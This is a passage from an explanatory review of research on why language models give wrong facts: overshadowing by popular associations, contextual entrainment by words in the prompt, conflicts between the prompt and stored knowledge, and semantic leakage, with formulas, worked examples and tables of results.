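The paper's main example is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un". Only "singer" distinguishes this prompt from the many statements about famous North Koreans who are politicians. "Singer" is one token and the other words are six, so L is (6 + 1)/1, or 7. With invented constants of 0.3 for β and 1 for L_c, and a base-10 logarithm, R is 0.3 × log 7, or about 0.25. Replacing "singer" with "pop singer and recording artist", counted as five tokens, lowers L to 11/5, or 2.2, and R to about 0.10. The error should therefore become less likely as the description of what the user wants gets longer, and more likely as the text around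 that description does. The formula can't hold for all values, since with these constants R would pass 1 at an L of about 2,150, though the experiments only went up to an L of 100.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts about times, places and other matters, and predicted the error rates using the formulas from the artificial data. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, or 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50%. The predictions were close, but the researchers had again set the popularity and length themselves. They say that precisely measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge is still an open problem, so the law can't yet predict how often a commercial model will get a given question wrong.

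The evidence offered for commercial-scale models is limited to individual cases. When asked for a very famous African machine learning researcher, a Qwen chat model answered with Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead". The second case fits the prediction about length, but a single pair of prompts can't rule out other effects of the rewording.

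The claim about model size is harder to accept as a general rule. Larger models showed more overshadowing in the artificial data, but in Kang and Choi's tests they recalled more facts. Both findings can be true, because R concerns rare statements that compete with popular ones in nearly the same words. The law therefore does not imply that a larger model will make more factual errors overall.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a decoding method, called CoDA, which changes how the program chooses the next token and needs no retraining. It masks words in the prompt one at a time and looks for a word whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. If "African" is such a word in the question about researchers, the model is probably ignoring it. The method then scores each candidate token y by comparing the two versions of the prompt:

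score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the word masked)

For example, suppose the model gives "Bengio" a probability of 40% with "African" in the prompt and 50% without it, while an African researcher's name gets 10% with the word and 1% without. Using natural logarithms, "Bengio" scores log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, and the other name scores log(0.1/0.01), or 2.30, so the method chooses the other name. Like PMI, which it resembles, the score favors rare items, so CoDA considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability.

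On the researchers' own test questions about times, the method raised accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% for Llama 2 7B-chat and from 39.5% to 61.2% for Mistral 7B. It also helped on two public tests in which the prompt contradicts stored facts. The improvement is large, but both models still got more than a third of the questions about times wrong, and both are small and old.

### How popular are the wrong answers?

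Most models' training text is secret, so Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, used Wikipedia as a substitute. They asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured an answer's popularity by its links across the language editions of Wikipedia, and its association with the subject by the number of articles that mention both.

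For ChatGPT, in a version of GPT-3.5, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, depending on the subject area. This sounds like a strong preference for famous names, but a wrong answer picked without regard to fame would be more popular than the correct one roughly half the time. The median scores show how much the result depends on the subject:

| Question | Correct answer's popularity | ChatGPT's wrong answer's popularity |
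|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 |
| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplace of a basketball player | 75 | 186 |

When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, it often named one of a few big cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. For films, the typical wrong answer was much more obscure than the correct one.

The figures for association are lower but are better evidence. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the subject in more articles than the correct answer did. Ni and colleagues give the example of a model that names a film's producer instead of its director. A randomly chosen director would hardly ever appear in an article about the film, so chance can't easily account for these figures.

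Users can't rely on the model's confidence to catch these errors. Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Across the six models, confidence in wrong answers averaged 0.765. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of shared articles. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after adjusting for the popularity of the question's subject and of the answer. For birthplaces, the correlation was close to zero. In the Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 7 to 32 billion weights, the link for films and songs was no weaker in larger models than in smaller ones.

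### Correct recall and association errors inside the model

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model's internal activity is a poor way to detect errors that come from an association with the prompt's subject, though developers have hoped it would reveal errors that the model's confidence conceals. They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual prompts, then blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the predictions changed. They labelled a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

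Inside the model, the associated errors looked much like correct recall. The representations of the subject were about equally strong, and a similar amount of information flowed from the subject to the last token. Both were weaker in unassociated errors. The researchers acknowledge that some of this resemblance follows from their labels, which they assigned by blocking that flow. They also altered the representations of the subject and of the last token directly, which had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors.

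The resemblance makes associated errors hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues tested detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3, the detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones.

Training the model to decline to answer had the same problem. After training on examples of unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts that led to such errors. But it also refused 28% of the prompts that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish between these two groups. When the model was trained on associated errors instead, its refusal rate for prompts that led to them rose to only 33%.

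Associated errors were also more common for subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up 1% of answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 14% of answers about the most-viewed, where they accounted for about three in ten errors.

Kang and Choi, Ni and colleagues, and Cheang and colleagues each give a figure for how many errors involve an association, but they measured different things:

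| Study | Model | What counts as an association error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Choi | GPT-J 6B | The wrong answer appears with the subject in more training documents than the correct one | 38% |
| Ni and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | The wrong answer appears with the subject in more Wikipedia articles than the correct one | 20–40% |
| Cheang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | The wrong answer depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does | 16% |

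Cheang and colleagues did not count how often words appear together in a corpus, so what they call an associated hallucination need not be an answer that often appears with the subject. The model might have learned a false statement about the subject, or confused two people with similar names. Such errors are easy to make. Even the paper gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a correct completion, but Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere.

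### Larger models and models that reason first

Corpus counts still predict recall in newer models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in the model's own training corpus that contained both the subject and the answer. Across groups of facts, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of recall was 0.93. Recall of individual facts was harder to predict. For English, the best rule was to predict recall whenever the subject and answer shared at least 108 documents. This rule was right 82% of the time, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been nearly as accurate.

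Researchers usually can't count how often words appear together in a commercial model's training text, so they test how well the model recalls facts about rare subjects. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references followed an S-shaped curve based on the logarithms of the model's size and of how well the training data covered the topic. On poorly covered topics, models invented references from a template. As coverage or size increased, recall improved steadily and then levelled off. The curve explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models, and the pattern also held in a wider set of 38 that included closed models. Larger models therefore recall rarer facts, but they still do better on common ones. *ShadowBench* (2026) found that this advantage for popular subjects grew with model size and appeared in every category for the largest models.

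Models may have more trouble retrieving rare facts than storing them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models stored rare facts nearly as often as common ones, within about 5 points, but that the gap in recall was much wider when they had to answer without reasoning first. Recall was also harder when a question departed from the patterns in the training text. If a model stores a fact but can't easily retrieve it, the model is more likely to answer with a common association instead, and reasoning before answering might help.

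Some evidence suggests that reasoning before answering helps models recall facts. In *ShadowBench*, models had to identify something from its associations, without its name. Those that reasoned first did better, because they could write out the hidden name and then use it to recall the answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested obscure facts on which sources give differing accounts. With reasoning turned on, the share of questions for which the model recalled every account rose by 13.99 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and by 12.89 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B. But in some cases the model treated one account as the consensus when reasoning and left out another that it had given without reasoning.

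More reasoning does not reliably produce more correct facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models with more computation on questions they had to answer from memory, and found no consistent gain in accuracy. Some models made fewer false claims only because they declined to answer more often. In other cases, the reasoning started from a wrong answer and added made-up details to support it. If association supplies that first answer, longer reasoning may only make it more convincing.

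## Words repeated from the prompt, and conflicts with stored knowledge

Prompts often include text besides the question, such as a retrieved document, a worked example or earlier conversation. The words in that text compete with what the model has stored about the subject. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B confidently completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with the right continent, but putting the word "Asia" before the sentence is enough to distract it.

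This is contextual entrainment, the rise in a token's probability merely because the prompt contains it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named the effect and measured it by comparing the token's logit with and without the extra text, or context:

entrainment of a token = logit with the context − logit without the context

The question on its own serves as the control prompt.

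### A random word is enough

Niu and colleagues put four kinds of text before questions about simple facts to find out how much the text's content matters. In the examples below, the question is always "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and the correct next word is "orange".

| Kind of context | Text before the question | Distracting token |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
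| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The models were GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3.1 8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions. In all five, every kind of context raised the logit of the distracting token. Without context, such a token typically has a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could multiply this by 10 to 100.

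The result for "Promotion" is the most informative, since neither the word's meaning nor any fact about mangoes can explain the rise. This distinguishes entrainment from semantic leakage, which depends on what a word means. Meaning still affects the size of entrainment. False statements raised the distracting token more than true ones did, and Niu and colleagues see this as a sign that models are especially vulnerable to misinformation, but they didn't establish why false statements had the larger effect. The cause may be surprise rather than falsity, since "green" is also a more surprising word than "white" in a sentence about the inside of a banana.

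A token with a probability of 0.1% still has only about a 10% probability after a hundredfold rise. In questions about capital cities, the distracting city rose on average from about 1,757th place among Llama 3.1 8B's candidates to about 38th, while the correct capital stayed in first place.

Context can also help without containing the answer. Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that the primary language of Russia is Russian came first, the top continuations changed to "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence made it clear that "language" was meant literally.

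### Entrainment heads and induction heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 in total. Niu and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for entrainment by giving each one a switch that could set its output to zero. They adjusted the switches by gradient descent to widen the gap between the correct token's logit and the distracting token's, with a penalty to keep the number of disabled heads small.

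They did this separately for each type of fact and found that between 2.9% and 10.7% of the heads were involved. For capital cities, 36 heads were involved. The table shows the average logit of the distracting city on facts they had not used in the search.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Without context | With context | Entrainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 8.75 | 12.99 | 4.24 |
| 36 heads off | 7.87 | 8.01 | 0.14 |

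Turning off the heads removed almost all of the entrainment but lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by no more than about 3 points. It's less certain that the heads' main function is to repeat words. The search rewarded any set of heads whose removal favoured the correct answer, so it could also have selected heads that make the distracting token more likely in some other way.

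Elhage and others (2021) and Olsson and others (2022) had already described induction heads, which copy from the prompt by continuing a sequence that has started to repeat. If a prompt contains "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", the model predicts "struction", even though the sequence is meaningless. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token that came before it. When "node" comes up again, the induction head attends to the token marked with "node", which is "struction", and raises its logit.

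An induction head needs a repeated prefix, but entrainment doesn't. Of the four contexts, only the random word clearly isolates entrainment. That word, "Promotion", is the first in its prompt, so it has no preceding word that could recur in the question. In the sentence about bananas, however, "white" follows "are", and the question about mangoes ends with "They are", so an induction head could raise the logit of "white" there. Part of the difference in effect size between the contexts may come from induction.

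### A possible origin in training text

A writer who has used a word once is more likely to use it again. An article that has mentioned pandas five times will probably mention them again, and a page that opens with "Promotion" is more likely than most to repeat that word later. A model trained to predict text should therefore learn to raise the probability of words that have already appeared in the passage.

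Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, checked this on more than 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They divided the text into stretches of 1,024 tokens and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a stretch, the more likely it was to come next. They concluded that models repeat words because doing so improves their predictions on the training text.

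Part of that rise may occur because words that appear twenty times in a stretch tend to be common ones such as "the", which are likely to come next anywhere. The count also shows only that the pattern exists in the text. Yan and colleagues didn't train models on text with different amounts of repetition to test whether the repetition causes entrainment.

Researchers measured how strongly models react to repetition. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then kept only one or two tokens of a repeated sentence and replaced the rest with random tokens each time. Even a single shared token became more probable. With two shared tokens, each repetition strengthened the link between them, an effect the researchers call token reinforcement. Within several repetitions, the probability rose from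 about 0 to 0.4 if the two tokens were adjacent and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them, with little difference between shorter and longer separations.

Token reinforcement helps explain why a few worked examples in a prompt can teach a model the format of an answer. After several multiple-choice examples, LLaMA-65B answered with one of the letters A to D, even when the researchers masked the questions and the text of the options. It gave one of these letters much less often when they replaced the option labels and the word "Answer:", because those labels had kept it to the format.

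The same links can also produce a wrong answer. In one case, LLaMA-65B had to judge whether a sentence expressed a positive sentiment. The examples in the prompt repeatedly paired "Answer:" with "True", and the model answered "True" for a sentence about circulation revenue falling by 5% in Finland.

### Entrainment in larger models

Yan and colleagues found that reinforcement grew stronger with model size, which they attribute to larger models learning the statistics of repetition more accurately. If so, larger models should also show more entrainment. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that this depends on the context. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, an open family with between 111 million and 13 billion weights, and fitted a power law to the results:

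E(N) = a × N^b

E is the entrainment of the distracting token, N is the number of weights, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted for each kind of context. Entrainment rises with model size if b is positive and falls if b is negative. For random words b was 0.217, so a model with ten times as many weights should have about 1.65 times as much entrainment (10^0.217). For false statements b was −0.330, so the same increase in size should cut entrainment to a little under half.

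| Context | Entrainment at 111M | Entrainment at 13B | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 |

If the other logits stay the same, including a random word in the prompt multiplies that word's odds of being the next word by about 2.3 (e^0.82) in the smallest model and about 7.2 (e^1.97) in the largest. The trends were the same in the Pythia models. From the 410-million-weight model to the 12-billion-weight model, entrainment by false statements fell from 4.85 to 2.06, while entrainment by random words rose from 1.68 to 2.78.

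Kukreja and colleagues explain the split by proposing that larger models are better both at reproducing patterns from the prompt and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have stored. A random word makes no claim, so only the copying applies to it. This interpretation is reasonable, but they measured only the models' outputs and did not look for the two processes inside the models.

Kukreja and colleagues' figures for false statements also measure something different from those of Niu and colleagues. In the earlier study, the false statement was about a different subject from the question, such as bananas when the question was about mangoes. Kukreja and colleagues used false statements about the same subject, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is". The question repeats the start of the false sentence word for word, which is ideal for induction heads.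 The false sentence also contradicts a fact that the model may know. An entrainment of 9.69 in a small model therefore reflects repetition, induction and weak knowledge of the fact together.

The baseline also changed. Without any context, the average logit of the false answer rose from 3.65 in the smallest model to 6.19 in the largest, although Kukreja and colleagues report no consistent trend in the baselines. That rise accounts for about a third of the fall from 9.69 to 2.30. Larger models may associate Munich more strongly with Germany, which leaves less for the context to add.

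Another difficulty is that logits have no fixed zero. Adding the same number to every logit changes none of the probabilities, so one token's logit means little unless it is compared with another's. The correct answer's lead over the distracting token avoids this problem, and Kukreja and colleagues report the figures needed to compare it:

| Context | Lead at 111M, without → with context | Lead at 13B, without → with context |
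|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.97 → −5.53 | 2.10 → 1.03 |
| Random | 6.27 → 5.54 | 10.42 → 8.24 |

For false statements, the correct answer's lead over the answer given in the prompt supports the paper's conclusion. Once the context had stated the false answer, that answer was well ahead in the smallest model, and the 13-billion-weight model was the only one of the seven in which the correct answer stayed ahead on average. For random words, the lead makes the finding less worrying, because larger models react more to a stray word but are less likely to give it as the answer. The random word reduced the lead by 2.18 logits in the largest model and 0.73 in the smallest, but the largest model started with a much larger lead. With the random word in the prompt, the correct answer was typically about 250 times as probable as that word in the smallest model and about 3,800 times as probable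 in the largest.

### From single words to whole sentences

*Better and Worse with Scale* tested older models and looked only at the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models from seven families, and asked whether a sentence in the prompt makes the whole sentence more probable as a reply. For example, they put "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how probable the model found "Paris is part of France." as the answer. They averaged the change over the sentence's tokens:

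sentence entrainment = average of [log p(token | context, question, sentence so far) − log p(token | question, sentence so far)]

They also used statements of opinion based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Sentence entrainment appeared for facts, falsehoods and opinions. It generally fell as models grew, across the 20 models they used to study size, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. For opinions, it fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest. This means that having the sentence in the prompt made each of its tokens, on geometric average, about 50 times as probable in the smaller model and 28 times in the larger. Entrainment also fell with size for true statements about other subjects, but rose slightly for false statements about the question's subject.

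Liu and Chu's result does not contradict the finding that random words have more effect on larger models, because they tested only complete sentences as context. Both studies found that true, related statements have less effect on larger models. They disagree only about false statements. Kukreja and colleagues found that the effect of these falls steeply with model size, while Liu and Chu found that it rises slightly.

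The difference in measures could explain this disagreement. Kukreja and colleagues scored only the false word, such as "Munich". Liu and Chu averaged over the whole sentence, and in "Tokyo is part of France" most of the words would be the same in a true answer. Their measure also has a ceiling, because a log-probability can't exceed 0. A model may predict a sentence almost perfectly once it is in the prompt, and the measured entrainment then depends mainly on how improbable the sentence was without the context. Larger models predict ordinary sentences better, so they would show less entrainment even if they copied just as readily. But they may assign a false sentence a lower probability than small models do, which would leave more room for a rise. Liu and Chu instead propose that smaller models resist repeating false statements more strongly. Researchers would need to compare the baseline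 probabilities as well as the changes to decide between the two explanations.

The context had more effect on sentences that were not in the prompt in larger models, even though entrainment fell. In Qwen3, an opinion in the prompt raised the log-probability of a supportive answer to a different question by 0.06 per token in the smallest model and 0.27 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of the topic and style of the context and rely less on its exact words.

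Liu and Chu also searched for entrainment heads in six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Niu and colleagues had concluded that these heads are specific to a type of fact, because they found a different set for each type. Liu and Chu repeated the search for 16 types of fact and selected the heads that appeared in at least half of the sets. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of all heads in each model.

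| Heads turned off | Average entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with a true but unhelpful statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random set of the same size as the shared heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Heads found for each type of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

According to the paper, the shared heads control entrainment, but turning them off removed only about half of it. Removing the rest required turning off the heads specific to each type of fact. When there was no distraction, this lowered accuracy more than turning off the shared heads did. The two conclusions about heads are compatible because some heads contribute to entrainment in general and others only for particular kinds of question.

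### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A prompt can also contain a false statement about the subject of the user's question. In Liu and Chu's experiment, statements such as "Tokyo is part of France" cut average accuracy from 68% to 30% in the three base models, and from 80% to 63% in the instruction-tuned ones. However, a model should not always ignore a prompt that contradicts its stored knowledge, because a user who supplies a document written after the model's training wants the model to use it.

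Jin and others (2024) proposed that some attention heads, called memory heads, bring in stored knowledge, while context heads bring in information from the prompt, and that the group with more influence determines the answer. Niu and colleagues dispute this division. They point out that Jin's method examined each head in isolation, although heads work together, and that a fixed label can't account for heads whose role changes with the type of fact.

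Ortu and others (2024) give a closely related account. Their prompts state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its ending, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model answers "Google" if it copies the prompt and "Apple" if it recalls the fact. Ortu and others report that a few attention heads in the later layers largely determine which answer the model gives, and that the heads that promote the fact do so mainly by suppressing the copied word. Two teams have since tried to replicate this account.

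Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed this for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. They first had to correct the test set, because GPT-2 small could not correctly answer almost half of the questions it was supposed to be able to answer. On the corrected set, it gave the true answer to only 5% of the prompts. When the researchers increased two heads' attention to the false word fivefold, the figure rose to 46%.

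The account worked much less well for Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the heads that appeared to matter most raised its share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the effect depends on more heads in this model, or the method failed to find the right ones. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt worked about as well as changing the heads in GPT-2 small. When they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the model gave the true answer 49.8% of the time. The prompt sets differed, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of the false statement's influence came from the unfinished sentence repeating its wording.

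The word at the start of the prompt had less effect. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" lowered GPT-2 small's share of true answers from 5.0% to 3.4%. Dotsinski and colleagues note that journalists often put such labels before a report on the evidence for a claim. The model may have learned what kind of text usually follows the label without treating it as an instruction to check anything.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads that favour true answers suppress only falsehoods or copying in general. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that copying would give the correct answer. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have reduced accuracy. But GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by five, and below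 70% when they multiplied it by ten. The heads suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false, so a name such as "memory head" would overstate what they do.

Many of the apparent successes at recalling facts were also easier than they looked, because the subject of the prompt contained the answer. This was true of 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. For example, "Nintendo DS Lite" contains the name of its maker. With the heads at ten times their normal strength, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In Pythia 6.9B, some heads favoured the false answer for questions about places and the true one for questions about languages. Campregher and colleagues warn that averages over all questions can hide such heads, because the opposite effects cancel out.

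### How well the model knows the fact

Experiments on whole answers have also produced very different results. Longpre and others (2021) found that models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it, while Xie and others (2024) found that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to how the passages were written. Longpre and others replaced a name in an existing text, so other details still fitted the original answer, while Xie and others used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it by varying passage quality.

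The new experiments instead tested whether models are less likely to abandon well-known facts than obscure ones when the prompt contradicts them. Jeripity Venkata gave five commercial and open models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, each with a sentence stating a false answer. In one version, the model received only the false sentence and the question. In another, it first answered the question on its own and then received the false sentence as a new source. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer for the least-viewed and most-viewed thirds of the subjects.

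| Model | False sentence alone: least → most viewed | After the model's own answer: least → most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 98.7% | 95.3% → 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.0% → 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 84.6% → 53.8% |

When the false sentence came alone, four of the five models almost always adopted it, however famous the subject. For most models, popularity made a clear difference only after they had given their own answer. In a regression on these cases, each 2.7-fold increase in page views (one unit of natural log) cut the odds of following the prompt by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Claude's coefficient was −0.391, so a tenfold increase in page views multiplies its odds by about 0.41. If Claude would adopt a false answer about one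 film 95% of the time, it would do so about 89% of the time for a film with ten times as many page views.

The 40% comes from Gemini, whose result is the least secure because it stopped being statistically significant when the analysis included replies that gave neither answer. Without Gemini, the range is 31% to 36%.

This fits the finding that models recall facts better when training text mentions them more often, with page views as a proxy for that frequency. But the lower odds for popular subjects could reflect how often the model knew the answer at all, so they don't show that a prompt gradually loses influence as a stored fact grows stronger. Without the false sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. For an obscure film, a model may have been guessing, and it is sensible to give up a guess when a source contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata lists whether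 the model answered correctly without the document among the factors that the regression did not control for.

The effect of answering first is also hard to isolate. The message after the model's answer began with a warning that a new source disagreed. The version with the false sentence alone had no such warning, so the wording may explain some of the models' greater resistance. In a third version, a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer before giving the false sentence. GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% when its answer was a separate turn in the conversation.

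Instructions made the largest difference. In a further test with 100 of the questions, all five models adopted the false answer essentially every time when instructed to use only the document. With an instruction to use their own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude and 11.8% for Gemini. Gemini had almost always adopted the false answer in the other versions, so it must have been able to retrieve a different answer but usually didn't. The instruction was much less effective for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, which still adopted the false answer 50.6% and 70.8% of the time. Popularity still mattered under this instruction. Llama's rate was 55.9% for the least-viewed subjects and 27.3% for the most-viewed.

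## Meanings carried over from unrelated words

A prompt word can change an answer without appearing in it. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver", a job many Americans associate with yellow. Contextual entrainment makes words from the prompt more likely to be repeated, so it could explain "yellow" in the answer but not "school bus". This is an example of semantic leakage, as is the "bamboo" that followed a mention of pandas.

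Gonen and colleagues define leakage as an undue influence, meaning that the answer is more closely related to the prompt word than one would expect in natural text. They have no measurements of natural text for comparison, and instead use a simpler test of whether adding a word to the prompt moves the answer closer to that word.

### The Leak-Rate

The test needs two answers from the same model. One is to a control prompt, such as "His favorite food is", and the other is to a test prompt, "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". An embedding model, a separate program that represents meanings as lists of numbers, then estimates how similar each answer is to "koalas". The pair gets a score:

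- 1 if the test answer is more similar to "koalas" than the control answer is
- 0 if it is less similar
- 0.5 if the two are equally similar

The Leak-Rate is the average score over all pairs, as a percentage. For example, the control answer might be "pizza", with an invented similarity to "koalas" of 0.15.

| Test answer | Similarity to "koalas" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| eucalyptus leaves | 0.60 | 1 |
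| salad | 0.16 | 1 |
| pizza | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| steak | 0.10 | 0 |

If a model gave these four answers in four runs, its Leak-Rate would be 2.5/4, or 62.5%.

A model that ignored the koalas would choose both answers from the same range of foods with the same probabilities. The test answer would then be the closer one as often as the control answer, and ties count as half, so the Leak-Rate would be about 50%. The scoring rule can also be written as

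Leak-Rate = 50% + (share of pairs that moved closer − share that moved away) / 2

A Leak-Rate of 75% can therefore mean that three quarters of the answers moved closer and a quarter moved away, or that half moved closer and the rest did not change. The rate measures how consistently a word pulls answers towards itself, not how far they move, so "salad" scores as much as "eucalyptus leaves", and a high rate could come from many tiny shifts.

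Another weakness is that the control prompt usually leaves out the whole sentence about koalas, so the comparison changes more than one word. A second control, such as "He likes chess", would show how much of the shift comes from adding any sentence about the man's tastes.

### Results for 13 models

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts on subjects such as animals, food, colours, songs and occupations, and gave them to three GPT models and ten Llama models. They measured similarity in three ways. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, while SentenceBERT and OpenAI's embeddings compare whole texts. All 13 models had Leak-Rates well above 50% on every measure. The table shows eight of the models.

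| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 65.1% | 73.6% |
| Llama 2 13B-chat | 71.5% | 65.2% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 65.9% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 78.1% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76.3% | 71.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 | 70.8% | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 70.4% | 85.0% |

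GPT-4's Leak-Rate is 61.2% on one measure and 84.4% on another, so a Leak-Rate means little without the name of the measure. Rates are comparable only when they come from the same measure and the same prompts.

Two native English speakers, who did not know the purpose of the study, also judged answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B Instruct. For each pair, they chose the answer more closely related to the prompt word, or neither. Their choices gave the Llama model a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, lower than the rate from any automatic measure. Part of the difference comes from the "neither" option, which counts as half and pulls the rate towards 50%. The judges agreed well with each other (0.68 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is complete agreement) but only moderately with BERTScore (0.39). The automatic scores are therefore better evidence about a model's average behaviour than about any single answer.

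Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than the base models they came from. On BERTScore, the difference was statistically significant for every pair except Llama 2 13B. Gonen and colleagues suggest that further training rewards answers that seem informative, and that "bamboo" seems more informative than "pizza". They left testing this explanation to later work.

Llama models leaked most at temperature 0, and generally less as the temperature rose. This pattern would fit if the prompt word mainly changes which answer is most likely, because at higher temperatures more of the variation between answers comes from random sampling. The GPT models showed no clear trend.

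### Idioms and other languages

Some prompts contained a word that was not used in its ordinary sense. In one prompt, a woman gave a man "the green light" for a project, and he then sent out invitations in an envelope whose colour was not given. GPT-3.5 described the envelope as "bright green to match the theme of the project". Nobody in the story likes green or owns anything green, so the literal meaning of the word must have influenced the answer.

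Other idioms are less convincing as single examples. GPT-4o wrote that a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking stayed at home the next day because she had hurt her ankle. An ankle is near a foot, but it is also one of the most commonly injured body parts, so the model might have mentioned it without the idiom.

Leakage also crossed between languages. Gonen and colleagues wrote some prompts entirely in Chinese or Hebrew, and others that began in one of these languages and ended in English. Based on human judges' choices, GPT-4o's Leak-Rates were between 70.6% and 78.4% in these four settings. A Chinese word for an animal and an English word for its food seldom appear close together in ordinary text, so direct co-occurrence is unlikely to explain the leakage in the mixed prompts. The association more probably runs through a meaning that the model has learned to represent in both languages.

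### Smaller models and repeated words

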